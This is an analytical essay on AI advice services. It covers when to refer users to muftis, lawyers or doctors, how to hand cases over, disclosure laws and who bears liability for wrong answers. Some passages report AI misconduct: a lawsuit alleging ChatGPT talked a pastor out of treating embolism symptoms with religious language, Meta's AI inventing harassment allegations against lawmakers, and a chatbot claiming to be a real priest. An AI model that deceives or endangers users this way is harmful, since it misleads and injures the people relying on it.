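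Of the triggers for passing a question to a human, rephrasing requires the most judgment. When a user asks again with a new detail, the system can't tell whether they are correcting their memory or changing the story to get the answer they want, so it shouldn't accuse them. It can say that the new detail changes the question enough that a scholar should hear the whole account.

### The four questions

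The system should normally answer the question about eye drops itself, because little is at stake and c is therefore large compared with H. But if the drops treat glaucoma and the person is thinking of stopping them for Ramadan, the danger trigger applies. The person then needs a doctor or pharmacist before a mufti, because untreated glaucoma can cause permanent loss of sight.

The angry husband's question meets at least four of the triggers: it lacks personal facts, it affects his wife, the authorities disagree about it, and it could lead to a remarriage that is hard to undo. He should see a mufti even if the model's confidence is 99%. The system can still explain what the mufti will ask, record the husband's account, and suggest that neither spouse do anything irreversible in the meantime.

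The tenant's case shows how a deadline can also be a reason not to refer. Suppose the chatbot has a 5% chance of getting the form or the date wrong, and a mistake would cost the tenant $10,000. The expected cost of relying on the chatbot is $500. A free legal aid lawyer would be wrong 1% of the time but has a 60% chance of replying before Monday. If no reply comes, the tenant has to guess, and 35% of such guesses are wrong. Waiting for the lawyer therefore has an expected cost of $1,460, made up of $60 from the lawyer's mistakes and $1,400 from wrong guesses.

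She does best if the chatbot tells her the form and date immediately and contacts the lawyer at the same time. A lawyer who replies on Saturday can still correct a mistake. The chatbot should leave her defence about the heating to the lawyer.

The system can handle a routine renewal of blood-pressure medication without passing it to a human when the patient's record is complete and normal. But if she mentions chest pain or sudden weakness on one side of her body, the system should tell her to call an ambulance, because she could die waiting for a doctor to review her request.

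### When referrals go wrong

Too many referrals can overwhelm the experts. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions a day and 2% of them, or 200, need a human. The system catches 90% of those but also flags 20% of the rest. The experts then receive 2,140 questions, but only 180 of these, or about 8%, need a human. At ten minutes each, the referrals would take about 45 people a full working day. If the system flagged only 5% of the questions that don't need a human, the experts would receive 670, a day's work for about 14 people, and 27% of those would need a human.

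False alarms can also make experts less attentive to the genuine cases. A mufti who has just sent back eleven simple questions about fasting may skim the twelfth message, which is about a marriage. The Kenyan clinical officers who dismissed valid AI alerts had a similar problem, although most of their alerts were worth reading.

Referrals can also change how users behave. Someone who asks a fatwa service three simple questions and is told each time to see a scholar may switch to an app such as SheikhGPT, which aims to answer almost anything. Others may learn to leave out the details that trigger a referral. If the husband finds that he is sent to a mufti when he writes "three times", he can delete those words and ask again, leaving the system with worse information. Both risks are plausible but largely unmeasured. A service can watch for the second by checking whether people return with a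 shorter version of a question it referred.

An AI system also fails when it refers someone to a human they can't reach. A person told "Please consult a qualified scholar" who can't find one is left to guess, yet the reply looks safe on a chart of coverage and risk because the system gave no answer that could be wrong. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about AI agents used in companies, offers a better way to evaluate referrals. It treats the AI and the route to human review as a single system and judges them together on reliability, oversight and cost.

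An advice service that followed this approach would track how many of the people it referred got an answer, how quickly they got it, and whether it was right. If no human is available, the system should say so. It can then give the general rule, name the fact it couldn't establish, and suggest the safest step for now. For the tenant, that would be taking the paper to the court clerk's window.

### A good handover

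The person who receives a referral should be able to start work without making the user repeat everything. A handover for the angry husband might look like this.

| Part of the handover | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Summary | He told his wife three times last night that she was divorced, and asks if they are still married |
| Facts gathered | He calls himself "furious", follows the Hanafi school and mentions one earlier divorce |
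| Still unknown | Whether he knew what he was saying, whether the earlier divorce was valid, and what his wife heard |
| What the system told him | The questions a mufti will ask, but no ruling |
| Urgency | His wife plans to leave for her parents' home on Friday, so he needs an answer by Thursday |
| Recipient | A named mufti, who will phone him at four o'clock, and a second mufti if the first is unavailable |

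The summary saves time but can introduce errors. If a model changes "furious" to "in a state of extreme rage", the new wording could sway the mufti's ruling. The handover should therefore quote the husband on anything that could be decisive and attach the full conversation. The list of unknowns matters as much as the facts, because it shows the mufti where to begin. The handover should leave out any draft ruling.

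An AI system should state urgency as a date or a time and give the reason for it. A label such as "high priority" doesn't help a legal aid lawyer choose between a tenant whose answer is due on Monday and one whose hearing is in three weeks.

A referral is much less likely to get lost if it names the person who will receive it. Connecting the user to someone immediately is better still, as the Manara robot in Mecca does with scholars on live video. Where that isn't possible, the system should send the case to a particular person, ask them to confirm that they have it, and try someone else if they don't reply within a set time. The user needs to know who will call, when, and what to do if nobody does. The system should also ask the user's permission before sharing the conversation, particularly if the conversation contains details about a spouse.

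The recipient should then record whether the case needed a human and what fact was missing. If muftis keep reporting that the system did not ask about earlier divorces, the developer can add the question. If they keep receiving the same simple question about fasting, scholars can approve an answer to it. Learning to defer also requires knowing where the muftis go wrong, so the office would need a second mufti to decide some cases independently.

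## What should users be told, and who answers for a wrong answer?

An advice service should tell its users that a machine is answering, whether a qualified human has reviewed this answer, which sources and school of thought the service relies on, and what it doesn't know. Most current laws on the subject require only the first of these. Telling users about a risk also doesn't settle who bears the loss when the advice is wrong. AI companies' terms leave much of that loss with the user, who by definition can't check high-trust advice. The organisation that offers the service is usually better able to bear it.

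### Four disclosures

The table shows how a fatwa service might word each disclosure for the husband who divorced his wife in anger.

| What the service discloses | Possible wording | What the husband can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine is answering | "An AI system wrote this reply" | Ask for a human, and not mistake a sympathetic tone for a scholar's concern |
| Human review | "Scholars approved the source in March, but none has read your question" | Decide whether to wait for a mufti |
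| Sources and school | "This follows Jordan's Board of Iftaa`; many Hanafi muftis would disagree" | Check whether he follows that authority, and read the ruling |
| What the system doesn't know | "The answer changes if you have divorced her before" | Supply the missing fact, or see that the answer may not apply to him |

A service can easily be vague about how its answers were reviewed. "Reviewed by scholars" could mean that a mufti read the husband's message, that scholars approved a bank of answers, or that a board meets twice a year. The husband needs to know what the scholars looked at and when.

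Naming the source can itself mislead users. A genuine Jordanian ruling could reassure the husband even if it doesn't cover his case, much as citations misled some of the doctors who used CORA. The last disclosure guards against this by naming the fact the ruling depends on. For the tenant, it might be one sentence telling her that if the paper has a case number, she must answer the court by Monday.

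### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the duty. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. The Act makes an exception where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with AI. That exception might cover an app called SheikhGPT, but probably not a character like Father Justin, which told users it was a real priest. The duty doesn't require companies to say whether a scholar checked the answer or which school it follows.

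California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. In an online chat, the notice must stay on the screen throughout.

The exemption gives doctors a reason to review AI drafts, but a patient who sees no notice can't tell whether a doctor wrote the message or skimmed a machine's draft. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained deliberate errors. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and only one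 doctor dealt with all four errors. California would not require a notice on a faulty draft that a doctor had read and sent unedited.

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in force since 1 June, sets the policy that lawyers and parties should not have to tell a court they used AI to prepare a filing. It instead offers judges a model rule under which anyone who files a paper prepared with AI must "independently ensure that it contains no fabricated or fictitious cases", and certifies by signing that they have done so. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026), the courts' advisory committee argued that this certification, already implicit in signing, would work better against invented citations than a disclosure requirement.

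Some New York judges had required parties to disclose their use of AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes Justice Peter Weinmann's rules, which made parties name the program, identify the passages it produced and certify that those passages were accurate. The 2026 order discourages such rules but leaves each court some discretion.

On 26 October 2026, the same advisory committee published a guide for attorneys on the risks of preparing court papers with AI. According to Yam News (2026), the committee tells attorneys to verify every fact, quotation and claim independently, using research services such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, to look for hidden bias, and to keep a written record of their checks. Attorneys still don't have to disclose their use of AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

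The courts' reasoning against disclosure to judges depends on a judge being able to look up a citation and an opposing party having good reason to do so. Someone who asks a chatbot about a marriage has neither safeguard, so the reasoning doesn't extend to users. A user's position is closer to that of a lawyer's client. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to consult the client when an AI tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) devote a guideline to communication, disclosure and consent.

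The model rule also applies to people without lawyers. If the tenant's court has adopted it, her signature on an AI-drafted answer certifies that she has checked it for invented cases. She probably has no Westlaw subscription, so a form that cites no cases is safer for her than a brief.

### New York's vetoed warning

On 20 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made every generative AI system in New York display a conspicuous notice that its output "may be inaccurate". The legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

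In 2024, Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including the bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and State Senator Kirsten Gonzalez. ChatGPT already displayed such a warning, but X's Grok put its warning in the terms of service, not on the screen where people type. The bill would have required every company to show its warning on screen.

Hochul said she supported guardrails on AI but objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". The bill would have covered artistic and expressive content that nobody takes as fact, and she thought this might violate federal free speech protections. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill on constitutional grounds, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied the governor. Vanel believed he had worked out flexible wording with the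 industry and hopes to reach a compromise with Hochul in 2027.

The objection about scope is reasonable, since a warning about accuracy makes little sense on a short story. It would be much weaker against a bill limited to legal and medical advice. Religious advice would be harder to include, because the state would be dictating what a mosque or church says about its own teaching. But even if the same notice had applied more narrowly, the tenant would have learned nothing from it about the particular answer on her screen.

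### Why a fixed warning says so little

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 80 of them are wrong. If every answer carries the same warning, the chance that an answer with a warning is wrong is:

P(wrong | warning) = P(warning | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(warning) = 1 × 0.08 / 1 = 8%

That was also the chance before the user read the warning. Now suppose the chatbot puts a warning on only 150 answers, including 60 of the 80 wrong ones. An answer with a warning is then wrong 40% of the time, and one without a warning about 2% of the time, so the user knows which answers to take to a human.

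A fixed warning can still inform new users that chatbots make mistakes, but only about once. After seeing it under a hundred good answers, they have good reason to stop reading it.

Experiments suggest that general warnings make people more sceptical without making them much better at spotting errors. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson asked 400 people either to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test or to estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered first on their own and again after seeing a language model's advice. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had its uncertain parts highlighted, and some left the reader to work out the final answer. These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not improve people's judgement of when to rely on the model.

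The way an AI words its uncertainty can also affect how much users rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues randomly assigned 404 people to answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. First-person doubt reduced reliance on wrong answers but didn't eliminate it.

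Labels that disclose AI involvement also have drawbacks. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice with different labels. People rated it less reliable and less empathetic if they thought it came from an AI, or from a doctor using AI, than if they thought it came from a doctor alone. Users have a right to know who is advising them, but the label lowers their trust in good and bad answers alike. Services may also be tempted to conceal useful AI assistance by naming only the doctor.

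The most promising warnings vary with the answer, as the traffic lights did in the trial of 72 doctors using ChatGPT. A service can vary its warnings without a perfect confidence score. For example, it can tell the husband that his message doesn't mention earlier divorces, which requires no estimate of the service's own reliability.

Even generic medical warnings have become rare in the answers themselves. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) report in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* that disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in under 1% in 2025. Users may have lost little if the old disclaimers were mostly boilerplate, but they would have lost more if the disclaimers had appeared mainly in answers to dangerous questions.

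### What the companies' terms require

OpenAI's usage policy of 29 October 2025 forbids people from using its services for tailored legal, medical or other licensed advice without "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes this as mostly a change of wording, because ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked. OpenAI said it hadn't changed how the model behaved, although some lawyers celebrated the policy as a ban on legal advice.

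Anthropic's usage policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, is more specific. It classes legal, medical and several other uses as high-risk when a business shows the output to consumers. A qualified professional must review such advice before it reaches consumers, and the business must disclose at the start of each session that it uses AI. The policy therefore requires sign-off and the first of the four disclosures. Much less, perhaps a sampled audit, might satisfy OpenAI's phrase "appropriate involvement".

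Both policies make most sense for a company that builds a product on someone else's model, since it can hire a lawyer or a doctor. They suit the tenant poorly if she types her question directly into ChatGPT or Claude, where no professional reviews the answer. She turned to the chatbot because she couldn't get professional help.

Critics say the terms exist to shift liability. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI wants users to accept that they rely on such advice at their own risk. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, said a malpractice claim usually requires some agreement to give legal advice, which the terms make harder to show. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel said OpenAI might countersue a user for breaking the terms, but he was unsure whether they would hold up as a legal defence. He expected the policy mainly to hurt people without lawyers, who would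 keep asking anyway.

The criticism seems right about individuals. A company can fairly ask users to describe their situation honestly, but it knows that many will rely on the answers. It could change what the model does as well as what the contract forbids.

Neither policy names religious advice. OpenAI's clause covers advice that requires a licence, and in most countries a fatwa doesn't require one. A developer could therefore build a fatwa chatbot on either company's model without involving a mufti, as long as the chatbot avoided the subjects the policies do cover. In practice, though, people mix religious questions with those subjects.

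### A pastor's blood clot

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on 22 July 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and putting engagement and profit ahead of safety. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals.

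The suit alleges that the bad advice was "often couched with spiritual guidance", according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* (2026) quotes one message in which ChatGPT told Winters that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail."

These are one side's claims. If they are accurate, the religious language matters because it could make waiting feel like an act of faith. A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes would do little to counter that, because the sentence about God isn't a factual claim a reader could check. The system needed to recognise the symptoms and tell him to see a doctor, whatever the conversation was nominally about.

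A human pastor who gave similar counsel might not be held liable. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. American courts have generally refused to recognise malpractice by clergy, partly because a judge would have to decide what competent religious counsel is. That reason is weak in Winters's case, because a court can decide whether someone with those symptoms needed a doctor without deciding any religious question.

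### Who should answer

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Four parties could bear the cost of wrong advice, and each controls something different.

| Who answers | What they control | What the person harmed can get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The facts they give | Nothing | Can't check the advice |
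| The developer of the model | How readily it guesses, gives in or misses danger | Compensation, if a court allows the claim | Doesn't choose every product's sources or reviewers |
| The body that deploys the system | Sources, triggers, review and corrections | Compensation, a correction, or a human to complain to | May be small, or protected by its own terms |
| A named professional with insurance | The answers they review | An insurance payment, and discipline of the professional | Costs more, and may take the blame for a system they had no time to check |

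Who should answer for a wrong answer depends on what caused it. If the tenant lies about the date on her summons, she should bear the result. If she leaves it out because nobody asked, the service is at fault. The deploying body is responsible if the library contains last year's deadline, and the developer is partly responsible if the model generates a false deadline instead of using the one in the library. When people use ChatGPT or Claude directly, the developer and the deploying body are the same company.

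A Canadian tribunal has already held a company responsible for its chatbot's mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the correct rule was elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

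Claims against developers are less certain. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* may test one such claim in the United States. In the EU, new product liability rules count software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury to health, so they might help someone in Winters's position, but they don't cover purely financial losses or a void marriage. It's unclear whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software or just bad information. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled, under the older rules, that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

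Liability also affects whether a service pays for human review. In the earlier invented example, the average cost per tenant was $800 without review and $620 with it, including the $300 fee. A service that must compensate tenants would therefore choose review, but one that owes them nothing would save $300 per tenant by skipping it and leave tenants to bear the average cost of $800.

But a service facing those costs might close, leaving tenants to guess, at an expected cost of $3,500 each. Insurance would partly solve this problem. If a tool causes $10,000 of harm once in 1,000 uses, compensating every victim costs about $10 per use, before the insurer's expenses. If a provider can't find affordable cover, its tool may be too unreliable to offer, although an insurer with no claims data could also overcharge for a reliable tool.

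For legal and medical advice, the organisation that deploys the AI should normally be the first to answer for a mistake, and it should be able to recover money from the developer if the model was at fault. Where someone has to judge the individual case, a named professional should also be answerable, as solicitors are for Garfield.Law. Naming a professional does little for the user unless that person has time to review the case and insurance to pay a claim.

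This arrangement is harder to copy in religion, because malpractice rules usually don't cover a mufti or priest. An institution can dismiss or discipline them, and a few governments go further. Egypt passed a law in 2025 that limits public fatwas to approved bodies and punishes violations. But a couple who separated because of a mistaken fatwa generally can't claim compensation from the mufti, so it would be odd to require a fatwa office to carry insurance only when it uses AI.

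The office can still accept obligations that don't depend on a court. It can put a scholar's name on each ruling that a scholar has actually judged, and its own name on everything else. It can give the husband a way to challenge an answer, have a second mufti hear the case, and tell both spouses if the ruling changes. If his wife has already moved out because of the first answer, the office could also pay her rent.
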